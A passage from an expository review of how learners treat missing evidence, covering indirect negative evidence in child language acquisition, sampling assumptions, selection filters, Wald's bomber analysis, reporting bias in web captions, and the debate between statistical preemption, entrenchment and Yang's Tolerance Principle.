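Pearl and Mis propose that children also learn from other pronouns. In "Look at the cute penguin. I want to hug it", the word "it" stands for "the cute penguin", adjective included. Their model learned from about 3,073 such examples and became almost certain that "one" should include any adjective just mentioned. They compared the model with the toddlers in the experiment by Lidz and his co-authors. Those toddlers saw a red bottle, then a red one beside a purple one. They normally looked at the familiar colour about 46% of the time, but about 59% when asked for "another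 one". The model reproduced this preference, although it gave the correct general category for "one" a probability of only 37%. The toddlers' behaviour therefore doesn't show that they had learned the adult rule, by the size principle or otherwise.

The simulations also depended on how many properties of an object the child has in mind, because this determines how big a coincidence it is that the second bottle is also red. The main results assumed ten. With five or fewer, even the learner that ignored the plain sentences failed to match the toddlers, while with twenty or more, the learner that used those sentences could succeed. The learner with the extra pronouns succeeded throughout. Pearl and Mis note that nobody can easily observe how many properties a toddler has in mind, so it is hard to say how much evidence the same sentences give a real child.

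### Permission, opportunity and choice

The rate *t* combines two things when a learner can't tell which occasions were opportunities. Zhao separates them by asking three questions about any missing form:

- Is it permitted?
- How often does an occasion call for its meaning? This is the opportunity rate, *q*.
- When an occasion does call for that meaning, how often would a speaker choose this form over its competitors? This is the choice rate, *r*.

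A permitted form then appears on a given occasion with probability *q* × *r*, and this product replaces *t* in the omission formula. A form may be missing because it is forbidden, because people rarely need its meaning, or because they prefer to express that meaning another way.

Learners can have evidence that a form is permitted before they hear it. Zhao built thirty artificial languages in which certain words could go only with certain nouns, and left some of the permitted pairs out of the training sentences. A simple statistical learner compared which words tended to follow each member of a pair. After 120 sentences, it ranked a permitted pair above a forbidden one about 94% of the time, though it had seen neither pair. When Zhao scrambled the words that followed, the learner's accuracy fell to about chance.

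Similar cues did not help predict how often people use a form. Zhao tried to predict how often nouns take "a" or "the" in recorded family speech from the one or two words that come next. This worked no better than using the average rate for all nouns. A learner may therefore have good reason to think a form is permitted, but little idea how much its absence should matter.

### Why varied contexts make silence more telling

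If a family rarely talks about gifts, a child may hear hundreds of conversations at home without hearing a particular grammatical way of describing them. The family's choice of topics is enough to explain that absence. If the form is also missing from conversations at school and with neighbours, and from books, the family's habits no longer explain all of the absence.

Zhao calculated the likelihood that a permitted form with an average rate of 0.2 would be omitted sixteen times. The result depends on where the omissions happen and what the learner is uncertain about.

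| What the learner believes about the rate | All sixteen in one context | One in each of sixteen contexts |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.2 everywhere | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Each context has its own unknown rate | 0.234 | 0.028 |
| Each context has its own rate, and the overall average is unknown too | 0.379 | 0.200 |

For example, suppose the rate in a context is either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability. The chance of two omissions in the same context is the average of 1 and 0.6², which is 0.68. The chance of one omission in each of two separate contexts is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The two chances differ because, in a single context, the first omission makes it more likely that the rate is zero, which makes the second less surprising. Zhao proves that splitting a context this way never weakens the evidence, whatever the distribution of rates, and strengthens it whenever the rates vary.

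When the overall average is also unknown, silence across varied contexts is weaker evidence, because the form could be rare everywhere. Adding new contexts still helps much more than adding observations in the same contexts. For the curves behind the last row of the table, doubling the number of contexts in a long record roughly halves the likelihood of the silence, while doubling the observations in each context from 100 to 200 reduces it by only about a sixth.

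Rates do seem to differ between contexts in real speech. Zhao examined the use of "a" and "the" in recordings of eleven families. After sorting nouns by word, number and grammatical role, Zhao found 195 cases out of 805 in which the adults of a family never used an article with a noun of that type. If every family had used articles at the same rates, there would have been about 170. Unusually long silences can therefore come from one family's habits or topics, even when the form is grammatical. The model was less accurate about long runs in the children's speech, where it predicted that 14% of samples of sixteen nouns would have no article, but the true figure was about 5%.

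### When the likelier candidate falls behind

Hearing related forms can make a silence more informative, because the learner can then estimate how often to expect the missing one. In another of Zhao's calculations, a learner starts 80% confident that a form is permitted. The learner checks twelve occasions for related forms that people use at similar rates, then finds the form itself missing sixteen times, four in each of four contexts. If none of the twelve occasions had a related form, confidence falls only to 70%, since such forms seem to be rare anyway. If three did, it falls to 27%, and if six did, to 4%.

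For the same reason, a form that initially seems more likely to be permitted can end up seeming less likely. Zhao's figures could describe the same construction with a common verb and with a rare one. The learner thinks it is 90% likely to be permitted with the common verb, and would then expect it on 30% of occasions. With the rare verb, the figures are 60% and 4%. Each omission multiplies the odds for the common verb by 0.7 and those for the rare verb by 0.96. The odds after *n* omissions are equal when:

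9 × 0.7ⁿ = 1.5 × 0.96ⁿ

This gives *n* ≈ 5.67. After five omissions, the construction still seems more likely to be permitted with the common verb (60%) than with the rare one (55%). After six, it seems less likely with the common verb (51%) than with the rare one (54%). After twenty, the probability is below 1% for the common verb and still about 40% for the rare one.

If learners reason like this, they should become surest about a gap when they had most reason to expect the missing form, even if they were initially inclined to accept that form. So far this is only a mathematical prediction. Zhao reanalysed experiments by Samara and colleagues on how people learn restrictions, but those experiments didn't vary the number of contexts separately from the number of examples. Zhao proposes experiments to test the effects of context, related forms and initial support.

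### What counting can't separate

Even when a form is known to be permitted, counting how often it appears can't reveal both *q* and *r*. If it appears on *y* of *N* independent occasions, the probability of that record is proportional to:

(*qr*)ʸ × (1 − *qr*)ᴺ⁻ʸ

This expression depends on *q* and *r* only through their product. A form whose meaning is relevant on 35% of occasions, and which speakers then choose 60% of the time, appears on 21% of occasions. A form with rates of 70% and 30% also appears on 21% of occasions. Zhao proves that we can't distinguish the two from any number of such counts, because doubling *q* and halving *r* leaves the probability of every possible record unchanged.

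Recording the opportunities to use the form solves the problem. Suppose an observer notes that 45 of 128 scenes called for the meaning, and that speakers used the form in 27 of those 45. The estimate of *q* is then 45/128, or about 35%, and the estimate of *r* is 27/45, or 60%. In Zhao's simulations with these true rates, the average error in *r* fell from 12 percentage points with 32 scenes to 3 with 512.

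How much a form's absence proves can depend on how often speakers needed its meaning. Suppose a learner has observed 100 occasions without the form, and knows that speakers who needed its meaning would choose it 30% of the time if it were permitted. If 80 of those occasions called for the meaning, the chance that a permitted form would never appear is 0.7⁸⁰, less than one in a trillion. If only five did, the chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A record that lists only what people said or made looks the same in both cases.

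## How does the way data were collected change what their gaps mean?

The calculations so far assume that an allowed form had a chance to get into the record, but that depends on how the data were collected. Psychologists who study learning distinguish two main cases. Under strong sampling, which Horning assumed, all the examples come from what is allowed, as when a child listens to fluent speakers. Under weak sampling, somebody picks examples without regard to the rule and then labels each one as allowed or not, as when a teacher makes up word strings at random and marks them right or wrong.

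### One gap, two readings

In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths (2016) built an artificial language in which the answer depends on this difference. Each sentence has a subject, an object and a verb, and the verbs differ in which word orders they allow. The table shows how often learners encountered each verb in each order, and whether those sentences were right or wrong.

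| Verb | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, right | 9, right | 6, wrong |
| B | 3, wrong | 18, right | 3, wrong |
| C | 18, right | 3, wrong | 3, wrong |
| D | 18, right | never shown | 6, wrong |

Suppose verb D either behaves like verb A, which uses orders 1 and 2 equally often, or allows only order 1. Under strong sampling, the 18 correct sentences reflect how speakers use D. The probability that all 18 would be in order 1 is 0.5¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000, if D behaves like A, and 1 if D allows only order 1. The absence of order 2 is therefore overwhelming evidence that D doesn't allow it.

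Under weak sampling, the grammar determines how sentences are labeled but not which sentences are chosen. Both hypotheses predict that D is right in order 1 and wrong in order 3, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the gap favors neither hypothesis.

A learner who ignores the gap can still make a guess from the other sentences. Hsu and Griffiths, in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (2009), trained a simple model to predict whether sentences were right or wrong. Its training data included 27 right and 3 wrong sentences in order 2, and 18 right and 6 wrong sentences with verb D. Since most sentences in both groups were right, the model predicted that D was allowed in order 2.

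### Do people notice the difference?

Hsu and Griffiths taught the language to 22 adults, using 96 sentences about cartoon animals. For half the participants, an adult character spoke all the grammatical sentences and a child character spoke all the ungrammatical ones, which was meant to suggest strong sampling. The other half guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then saw the answer, which was meant to suggest weak sampling. Both groups received the same sentences and the same information about which were grammatical.

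Most people in the first group judged that D was not allowed in order 2, and most in the second judged that it was, a statistically significant difference (χ² = 7.28, p < .01). But when participants described scenes themselves, the groups did not differ reliably. Even in the second group, only 20% of the sentences with D used order 2. The second group seems to have learned that D didn't normally appear in order 2 without concluding that it wasn't allowed there.

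The first group was also more likely to reject sentences it had heard. It accepted verb A in orders 1 and 2 only 68% and 72% of the time, compared with 100% in the second group, and many participants said afterwards they hadn't expected a verb to have two orders. Hsu and Griffiths therefore ran a second experiment with 50 people. They added another verb that allowed both orders and told everyone that some verbs might be grammatical in more than one context. The two groups still reached opposite majority judgements about the missing form (χ² = 7.611, p < .01). A third experiment, with 80 people, found a similar effect for contractions.

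The child character complicates the first group's reasoning, because the child only makes mistakes yet never uses D in order 2, which is slight evidence that this order is correct. If it were wrong, and the child chose evenly between the two wrong orders, all six mistakes would be in order 3 with probability 1/64. The adult's 18 sentences are much stronger evidence, so the odds still favour "not allowed" by 4,096 to 1. When Hsu and Griffiths removed the incorrect sentences from the strong-sampling version, the groups still differed in the same direction, but the difference was only marginally significant. They tested no children, so it remains open whether young learners make the same distinction.

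### Filters

Many records fit neither description, because a filter let some cases in and kept others out. A learner who knows about the filter should compare each example only with the others that could have got through:

probability of seeing an example = probability of the example under the hypothesis ÷ total probability of everything the filter lets through

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested whether people allow for how data were collected. They asked 225 people to imagine exploring a planet for a substance called plaxium. Everyone saw the same 12 small rocks, all containing plaxium. One group learned that a robot had collected the rocks and that its claw could pick up only small ones. The other learned that the robot had selected rocks with a camera that detects plaxium. Participants then judged whether larger rocks would also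 contain plaxium.

Suppose half the planet's rocks are small, and one small rock in ten contains plaxium. Large rocks either contain it equally often or never do. The camera selects only rocks with plaxium. If large rocks contain it equally often, each rock in the sample has a 1/2 chance of being small, so the probability of 12 small ones in a row is 1 in 4,096. If large rocks never contain it, the probability is 1. The claw picks up only small rocks, so its sample would contain no large ones under either hypothesis, and their absence is not evidence for either.

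People's judgements followed this pattern. After two rocks the groups did not clearly differ, as we would expect, since two small rocks in a row could easily be chance. After six and twelve rocks, the camera group was less willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium.

In an earlier experiment, Hayes and colleagues showed 100 students small birds with plaxium in their blood. Some students also saw five other animals without it. Seeing these animals made students who thought the researchers had collected only small birds much less likely to expect plaxium in other species. It had little effect on those who thought the researchers had selected animals for having plaxium, presumably because the absence of other species had already made them doubt that those species had it.

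People were less reliable when they also had to consider how common the missing cases were. If large rocks are rare, a camera will rarely find one even if they contain plaxium. In an experiment with 789 people, some learned that small rocks outnumbered large ones by six to one, and others learned the reverse. The ratio did not clearly change how much the choice between claw and camera mattered, but it did in a later experiment, where it was about 25 to one and participants saw it as two columns of rocks.

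Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first presentation wasn't noticeable enough, but the change in the ratio may have mattered too. With nine rocks in the sample and large rocks outnumbered six to one, a camera would find only small ones about 25% of the time even if size made no difference to plaxium. At 25 to one, it would do so about 70% of the time. The gap was still moderate evidence at six to one, but very weak evidence at 25 to one.

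In the rock experiments, participants also had to pass a quiz on the instructions before starting. Outside the laboratory, people may not know that a filter exists. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a manager who studies current employees to learn what makes people good at the job, and forgets about the applicants the company turned down.

### Examples from a helpful informant

People often choose examples to teach something, and the examples they leave out can then be informative. Suppose a helpful informant tells you that Mozart's music produces a certain kind of brain wave and the sound of a waterfall doesn't. If only classical music produced it, the informant would probably have chosen a closer counterexample, such as Metallica's music. They chose a waterfall, so the effect probably extends to music in general, including Nirvana's.

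*How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 200 people and four topics. Some participants learned that people in an earlier experiment had judged the negative example helpful. Others picked it themselves from 49 face-down cards, which they believed listed random facts. The negative example made the first group 0.41 standard deviations more willing to extend the property to cases like Nirvana. In the second group the effect was only 0.07, and the analysis favoured no effect. The groups also saw different practice and filler questions, designed to make each cover story believable, so the cover stories alone may not account for the whole difference.

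A milder version of this effect doesn't require a helpful informant. If there are *n* possible items and a hypothesis says that |*H*| of them have the property, a negative example drawn at random from the rest has probability:

1 ÷ (*n* − |*H*|)

Suppose there are 100 sounds, of which 10 are classical music and 40 are music of any kind. The probability of choosing the waterfall at random as a negative example is 1/90 if only classical music has the effect and 1/60 if all music does, so the waterfall favours the wider hypothesis by 1.5 to 1. This is the size principle in reverse, because a wider rule leaves fewer negative examples to choose from. In simulations by Voorspoels and colleagues, random negative examples produced too small an effect to match people's answers, but a model with a helpful informant came closer.

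### Data missing because of their own value

Statisticians make a related distinction when they deal with incomplete data. They call values "missing at random" if, after accounting for what is known, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. Suppose older people skip a survey's income question more often than younger people, but within each age group high and low earners skip it equally often. The missing answers are then "missing at random", though the name is misleading because the gaps follow a pattern by age.

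If people skip the income question because they earn a lot, the missing answers are "missing not at random". Suppose half the people in a town earn more than £30,000. Everyone below that figure answers, but only half of those above it do. Two thirds of the answers will then come from the lower earners, which makes the town look poorer than it is. A researcher who knows why people skip the question can still conclude that every blank belongs to someone earning more than £30,000. But no one can work out the reason from the answers alone, because the same forms could come from a poorer town where people skip the question by accident.

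A famous example is the thinly documented story that the American military in the Second World War planned to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald told them to protect the places with none. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the only evidence about this work is Wald's own memoranda and two short, vague mentions in a memoir by Allen Wallis, and anything else about it should count as fiction.

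Wald's memoranda, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, reprinted in 1980, deal with this kind of missing data. They cover what analysts can learn about the risk to planes from the damage on those that came back. CNA, the American research organisation that issued the reprint, notes that analysts also used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

In a simplified example with invented figures, 200 planes each take one hit and 160 return. Of those, 20 have a hole in the engine and 140 have one elsewhere. If engines make up a quarter of the area that enemy fire can strike, about 50 planes should have been hit there, which is more than the returning planes suggest. About 30 of those 50 are missing, so an engine hit brings down about 60% of planes, compared with about 7% (10 of 150) for a hit elsewhere.

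The shortage of engine holes is therefore a sign that engine hits are dangerous, although it could easily look like a sign that shots seldom land there. To tell the difference, the analyst needs to know how many planes went out and where shots normally land, which can't be learned from the returning planes alone.

### Too obvious to mention

Written records also have gaps because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), call the resulting mismatch between text and reality "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed". Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" were almost 400 times as common as the same phrases with "spleen", though nearly everyone has both. People wrote that somebody "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time".

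Gordon and Van Durme partly explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People also write about what interests them. American motorcycles crashed 101,474 times in 2006 and aeroplanes 83 times, but web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Writers can therefore leave something out either because it never happens or because it is almost always true. Hardly anyone writes that a man walked through a wall, or that a man with two legs walked through a door. Writers also have many opportunities to mention that people breathe, but they almost never choose to. A learner who considers only the opportunities would conclude from the omission formula that people don't breathe.

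Some facts that people leave unstated can be inferred from what they do say. "Both my legs hurt" suggests that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for such sentences, in which the writer takes a fact for granted or remarks on an exception to it.

Reporting bias also affects models that learn from pictures and captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched about two billion web captions for four kinds of information that people tend to leave out. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions described where one thing was in relation to another, 0.1% mentioned something absent from the picture, about 0.2% placed the scene before or after some event, and 1.7% gave a count. By comparison, 3.2% contained the word "black".

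Models trained on these captions had trouble with what the captions left out. One test showed a picture with four captions of the form "a photo of a dog that is not brown", only one of which was true. OpenCLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, chose the true caption 11% to 13% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They tended to ignore the "not". Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, more computing power barely helped with negation and didn't help with spatial relations or time, but it improved counting.

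Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't solve the problem. Their results support this for OpenCLIP, but it is less clear for other models. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored about 97% on both spatial relations and time, but only 65% on negation. Its training data are secret, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it learned these skills from ordinary text and captions or from examples collected to teach them.

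The same study also shows that people leave these things out by choice. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 photographs. With standard instructions, people mentioned what was absent in 2 captions out of 100, compared with 52 when the instructions asked for such information. The number of captions that placed the scene in time rose from 2 to 44. Since the photographs were the same, the difference came from what the writers chose to mention. When asked for longer captions, people added more of what they already tended to mention, but not more of what they usually left out. Captions written by a language model had similar gaps, presumably because the model had learned from human writing.

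### A test for gaps

Before treating a gap as a prohibition, a learner can ask what could have caused it and whether it would exist even if the missing thing were allowed. For example, a developer may have deliberately removed a subject from a model's training text, or chemists may never have written up their failed reactions. If the gap would exist either way, it is no evidence of a prohibition.

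Suppose a learner reads ten thousand recipes from a website for cheap meals. None of them uses rhubarb leaves or truffles, and none mentions peeling a boiled egg before slicing it. Many recipes use rhubarb stalks, so the cooks already had the leaves at no extra cost. If the leaves were good to eat, somebody would probably have used them, so their absence is evidence that they aren't, and they are in fact poisonous. Truffles are too expensive for the website, so they would be missing whether or not they were safe. The writers don't mention peeling the egg because every reader already does it. A learner who doesn't know what truffles cost, or that people peel eggs, could take all three gaps as prohibitions.

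## Do people learn restrictions from a competing form, or from frequency alone?

A child may hear the verb "laugh" hundreds of times without ever hearing "Daddy laughed the baby". To learn from that absence, the child has to decide which of those sentences were opportunities to say it. Psychologists have disagreed about this for thirty years. According to the entrenchment theory, every sentence with "laugh" counts, including "the baby laughed". According to the theory of statistical preemption, only sentences meant to express the same meaning as the missing form count, such as "Daddy made the baby laugh".

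### What each theory counts

Martin Braine and Patricia Brooks proposed in 1995 that once children have learned to use a verb in one pattern, that pattern tends to block new uses of the verb in others. Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues (2015), in *Preemption versus entrenchment*, describe how this could work as an inference. The child has heard "laugh" so often that "laughed the baby" would have come up by now if people said it. The child doesn't need to think this through, since in a simple neural network, strengthening the links between "laugh" and the patterns it occurs in weakens its links to all the others. The theory predicts that "Daddy laughed the baby" will sound worse than "Daddy giggled the baby", because "laugh" is the more common verb.

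A more precise version, which Anatol Stefanowitsch published in 2008, compares the number of times a verb occurs in a construction with the number we would expect if verbs and constructions combined freely:

expected uses = uses of the verb × uses of the construction ÷ uses of all verbs

Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, give Stefanowitsch's example of "Dad said Sue something nice". His collection of texts contained 136,551 verbs, including 3,333 uses of "say", and 1,824 uses of the construction in "Dad told Sue something nice". If "say" combined freely with this construction, it should have appeared there about 44.5 times, and the probability of it never appearing would be less than one in a billion billion. It never appeared.

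The method's weak point is its assumption that an allowed verb will appear in a construction as often as the average verb does. Boyd and Goldberg object that people often put common verbs to new uses. "Swim" and "cough" nearly always occur without an object, but a children's book about dinosaurs has "Aladar swam his friends to the mainland", and a website describes a python that "coughed her back out". Both uses are fine, but because the verbs are so common, the method would count their absence from the construction as evidence that they aren't allowed there. The method also can't explain how people learn that a rare verb doesn't fit a rare construction, since they would never have expected to hear the two together.

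The linguist Adele Goldberg has done much of the work on statistical preemption. On this theory, the learner understands roughly what a speaker means and has some expectation of how they will say it. A child who half expects "Daddy laughed the baby" hears "Daddy made the baby laugh" instead. Hearing this once is weak evidence against the shorter form, because the speaker may have slipped or had another reason for using the longer one. If it keeps happening, the child concludes that the shorter form isn't available. Hearing "the baby laughed" has no effect, because nobody would use it to report that Daddy caused the laughing. The theory therefore predicts that "laughed the baby" will sound worse the more often people say "made the baby laugh", regardless of how often they say "the baby laughed".

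Brooks and Tomasello tested the effect of a competing form in a 1999 experiment with invented verbs, which Boyd and Goldberg describe. Some six- and seven-year-olds heard only sentences like "the cow is chamming", while others also heard the competing form, "Ernie's making the cow cham". The experimenter then asked what Ernie did to the cow. Children who had heard the competing form were less than half as likely as the others to answer "Ernie chammed the cow".

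### Why word counts struggle to separate the theories

With real verbs the theories are hard to tell apart, because every sentence that counts as evidence for preemption also counts as evidence for entrenchment. "Daddy made the baby laugh" contains "laugh", so it adds to both totals. Verbs that are common overall also tend to be common in the competing form.

Children are more willing to accept "vanished the rabbit" than "disappeared the rabbit". Supporters of entrenchment attribute this to "disappear" being the more common verb. But Boyd and Goldberg found that phrases like "made the rabbit disappear" were also about ten times as frequent as ones like "made the rabbit vanish" in a large collection of American English, so preemption explains the result equally well.

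Ambridge and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using a broad set of errors. They asked 72 people in each of three age groups (five to six, nine to ten, and adults) to rate sentences on a five-point scale. The sentences included "Bart laughed the girl", "Homer poured the cup with water" and "an hour was lasted by the film". For each verb, the researchers counted how often it occurred overall and how often in the construction closest in meaning to the error.

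Overall frequency predicted the ratings of the two older groups, as entrenchment implies, but the frequency of the competing construction did not. Ambridge and colleagues also doubt that children hear enough competing forms to learn from. In their sample of speech to children, the "made the baby laugh" construction accounted for only 0.4% of uses.

Earlier judgement studies had given mixed results. For errors like "I said her no", the frequency of the competing form ("I said no to her") had an effect even after the researchers controlled for overall frequency. For errors like "poured the cup with water", this effect disappeared with the same control. Ambridge and colleagues warn that such controls become unreliable when the two measures are closely correlated, and in the study of "pour" and similar verbs the correlation was 0.7. In 2018, Ambridge and three other researchers published four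 reanalyses and an extended replication, and reported effects of both the competing form (preemption) and overall frequency (entrenchment).

A better test uses verbs for which the two theories make different predictions. "Swim" is much more common than "backstroke", so entrenchment predicts that "the lifeguard swam the children to shore" will sound worse than "the lifeguard backstroked the children to shore". Preemption predicts no difference, because neither sentence has an obvious competing form that people regularly use instead. Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, found that people judged the two about equally good, while "disappear a rabbit" still seemed worse than "vanish a rabbit". So a verb's frequency apparently makes a new use sound worse only when there is a competing form.

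### Three experiments with "asleep"

Boyd and Goldberg looked for preemption in the adjectives that Yang discusses, such as "asleep" and "afraid", which can't go before a noun. Meaning doesn't explain the restriction, since "the sleepy boy" and "the scared child" are fine. Sound doesn't explain it either, since "the astute comment" and "the aloof woman" are also fine. Unlike "astute" and "aloof", "asleep" divides into "a-" and a related word, "sleep".

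In each experiment, about 20 American students saw pairs of animals on a screen with a word under each one. One animal moved to a star, and the student answered a question such as "Which cow moved to the star?" using the exact word shown. They could say either "the asleep cow" or "the cow that's asleep". Some of the words were invented, including four that looked like "asleep": "ablim", "adax", "afraz" and "agask".

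Before their turn, the students watched the experimenter demonstrate the task, and only this demonstration differed between the experiments. In the first, the experimenter used no words like "ablim". In the second, the experimenter used two of the four such words three times each, in sentences like "the pig that was ablim moved to the star". In the third, the experimenter also used two of the words three times each after the noun, but in sentences like "the hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star". Since nobody says "the proud of himself hamster", the speaker had to put the description after the noun anyway. The table shows how often the students put each type of adjective before the noun.

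| Type of adjective | No examples of "ablim" | "That was ablim" | "That's ablim and proud of himself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, like "ablim" | 62% | 24% | 89% |
| Invented, like "chammy" | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| Familiar, like "asleep" | 20% | 14% | 31% |
| Familiar, like "sleepy" | 78% | 90% | 94% |

Six sentences with a competing form reduced "the ablim pig" from 62% of answers to 24%. The students used this word order in 28% of answers for the two words they hadn't heard in the demonstration and 20% for the two they had. That difference was not reliable, so they seem to have applied the restriction to the whole group. When "proud of himself" accounted for the word order, the same number of examples produced no such drop.

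This is hard to explain by entrenchment. The students heard "ablim" and a similar word after a noun six times in both the second and the third experiment, so a learner who only counts uses should have responded the same way in both. Instead, they treated the third demonstration much as people treated the robot whose claw could only lift small rocks. The speaker had no chance to say "the ablim hamster", so its absence was not informative.

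Very young children can reason like this about actions. Boyd and Goldberg describe a 2002 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her head. If her hands had been free, most of the children used their own heads a week later. If she had been holding a blanket around herself, most used their hands. In a similar experiment, dogs copied another dog that worked a device with its paw, but not if that dog had a ball in its mouth.

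### Yang's objection

Yang accepts the experimental results but thinks they show only that the students knew English. On his reading, they recognised "ablim" as another word like "asleep", and "the pig that was ablim" made them more confident of this. In the third experiment, joining "ablim" to "proud" suggested that both were ordinary adjectives. The experiments would then show how adults extend a restriction they already have, rather than how a child acquires one.

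Yang then asked whether children hear enough competing forms to learn the restriction by preemption. He searched about 180,000 utterances addressed to children for relative clauses with an adjective, such as "anything that is sharp". He found only 65, about one in 2,800 utterances, and they contained 46 different adjectives. A typical adjective therefore occurred in this form once, if at all.

A child relying on preemption would also draw wrong conclusions from these few examples. Eighteen of the 46 adjectives never occurred before a noun in the same sample, so the child might conclude that they can't. That would be right for six of them but wrong for the other 12, including "annoying", "jolly" and "washable". The child would also fail to learn this restriction for nine of the 12 words like "asleep" in the sample. A search of 4.3 million words found only one more of them in a relative clause,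 "asleep" itself.

Yang points out that the theory should also work in reverse. Children hear "green" before nouns thousands of times but almost never hear "the frog that is green". If hearing one form rules out the other, they should conclude that the second form is impossible.

### A threshold for exceptions

Yang's alternative begins with the resemblance between words like "asleep" and words of place. Children can learn this resemblance from phrases like "wide awake" and "right ahead". In the 4.3 million words, eight of the 12 words like "asleep" occurred in such phrases. The child has to decide whether eight is enough to treat all 12 alike.

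For this Yang uses a formula that he calls the Tolerance Principle. Yang (2018), in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, states it for a rule that could apply to *N* words, *e* of which do not support it. The learner extends the rule to new words only if:

*e* ≤ *N* ÷ ln *N*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from an argument about processing speed. Exceptions slow people down when they use words that do follow the rule, so once there are too many exceptions, it is quicker to remember each word separately. The share of exceptions a learner can tolerate is 1/ln *N*, which falls as the vocabulary grows.

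| Words the rule could cover | Exceptions tolerated | Share of the words |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.8 | 40% |
| 100 | 21.7 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 144.8 | 14% |

With 12 words like "asleep", the limit is 4.8 exceptions. The rule holds even if the four words that never occurred in the right kind of phrase are all exceptions, so the child can apply the restriction on words of place to the whole group. The formula also gives a sensible result for the English past tense. About 120 verbs have irregular past tenses, so the "-ed" rule holds if there are at least 680 regular verbs, and there are many more than that.

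The same formula can explain why children are cautious about extending a pattern to new verbs. If a child has heard too few verbs in the pattern, the number not heard in it exceeds the limit, and the child keeps to the verbs already heard in it. This could prevent some errors without the child searching for suspicious gaps. But the formula still uses absence as evidence, because a word the child has never heard in the pattern counts against the rule exactly as a known exception does, whether there were a thousand opportunities to use it or none.

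Goldberg (2018) argues in *The sufficiency principle hyperinflates the price of productivity* that this makes the formula far too demanding. If a rule could apply to 100 words, the learner has to hear it with at least 78 of them before extending it to the rest. English speakers readily attach "pre-" to new nouns, as in "pre-tornado" or "pre-Trump". A speaker who knows 1,000 suitable nouns and names would first have to hear "pre-" with about 855 of them, even if there were no exceptions, and remember each one to know when the total had passed the threshold. It is hard to believe that anyone has heard "pre-" with so many words. Adopting the rule earlier, when the speaker knew fewer nouns, would not solve the problem, because on Yang's account learners give up a rule if the evidence for it falls below the threshold as their vocabulary grows.

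The case of "asleep" doesn't really test the formula because, as Yang notes, a simple majority of eight out of 12 would give the same result.

### The reply to Yang

Goldberg and Boyd (2015), in *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, dispute that adjectives like "asleep" resemble words of place. They searched 450 million words of American English for these adjectives after "right", "far", "straight" or "well". They found almost none apart from "well aware", which occurred 1,591 times, and "asleep" never followed any of the four words. Ordinary adjectives occurred there much more often, with "far greater" alone appearing about 1,300 times. The search did not cover two of Yang's examples, "wide awake" and "fast asleep", but these look more like fixed phrases than signs of a general pattern.

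They also point out that five of Yang's 12 words ("across", "ahead", "apart", "around" and "away") are words of place, so it isn't surprising that they behave like words of place. Without those five, seven words remain, and only "asleep", "awake" and "aware" have the supporting phrases. That leaves four possible exceptions, which is above the limit for seven words (7 ÷ ln 7, or about 3.6), so by Yang's own formula the child should not generalise.

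The resemblance also wouldn't fully explain the restriction, because some words of place can go before nouns, as in "the outside world" and "the inside track".

On preemption, Goldberg and Boyd reply that Yang counted the wrong sentences. Any sentence with the adjective after the noun can be evidence if the listener would have expected the adjective before the noun in that context. Many simpler sentences meet this condition, though many relative clauses don't. Children often hear "be careful", but this isn't evidence against "a careful child", since "be a careful child" would be a clumsy warning. Similarly, hearing "the green frog" doesn't rule out "the frog is green", because the two usually serve different purposes. Children also know that other colour words occur in both positions.

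This answers Yang's examples but makes the theory harder to test. Yang could count relative clauses with a computer, but counting the contexts where a listener would have expected "the asleep cat" means judging each one separately, which Goldberg and Boyd admit is hard to automate. So Yang has shown that one type of evidence is scarce, but neither side has shown how much of the relevant evidence children hear.

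Researchers also disagree about when children learn the restriction. In about 1.9 million words of child speech, Yang found some 2,300 uses of words like "asleep", and only one, an "alive", came before a noun. The children were just under three on average, so he concluded that they learn the restriction early. Goldberg and Boyd reply that the children may just have been repeating these words in the positions where they had heard them. When Hao gave a version of the animal task to children and teenagers aged six to 17, those under ten did not reliably avoid phrases like "the asleep cow".

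If the restriction takes ten years to learn, scarce evidence is less of a problem for preemption. By age four, children with well-off parents have heard about 45 million words, ten times as many as Yang searched. Learning it that late is harder to reconcile with Yang's view that a year of speech contains plenty of evidence.

Recent exposure is a poor explanation for why the students in the second experiment said "the cow that's ablim", though Yang had also suggested it. The demonstrations in all three experiments contained equal numbers of both word orders, and the students also avoided putting the two unheard words before a noun. Goldberg and Boyd agree with Yang that the students were relying on a category they already had, so the experiments can't show how that category first arises.

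### Starting from nothing

Researchers can avoid the influence of English by teaching people an invented language. This also lets them decide which kind of evidence each learner gets, which isn't possible with English verbs like "laugh".

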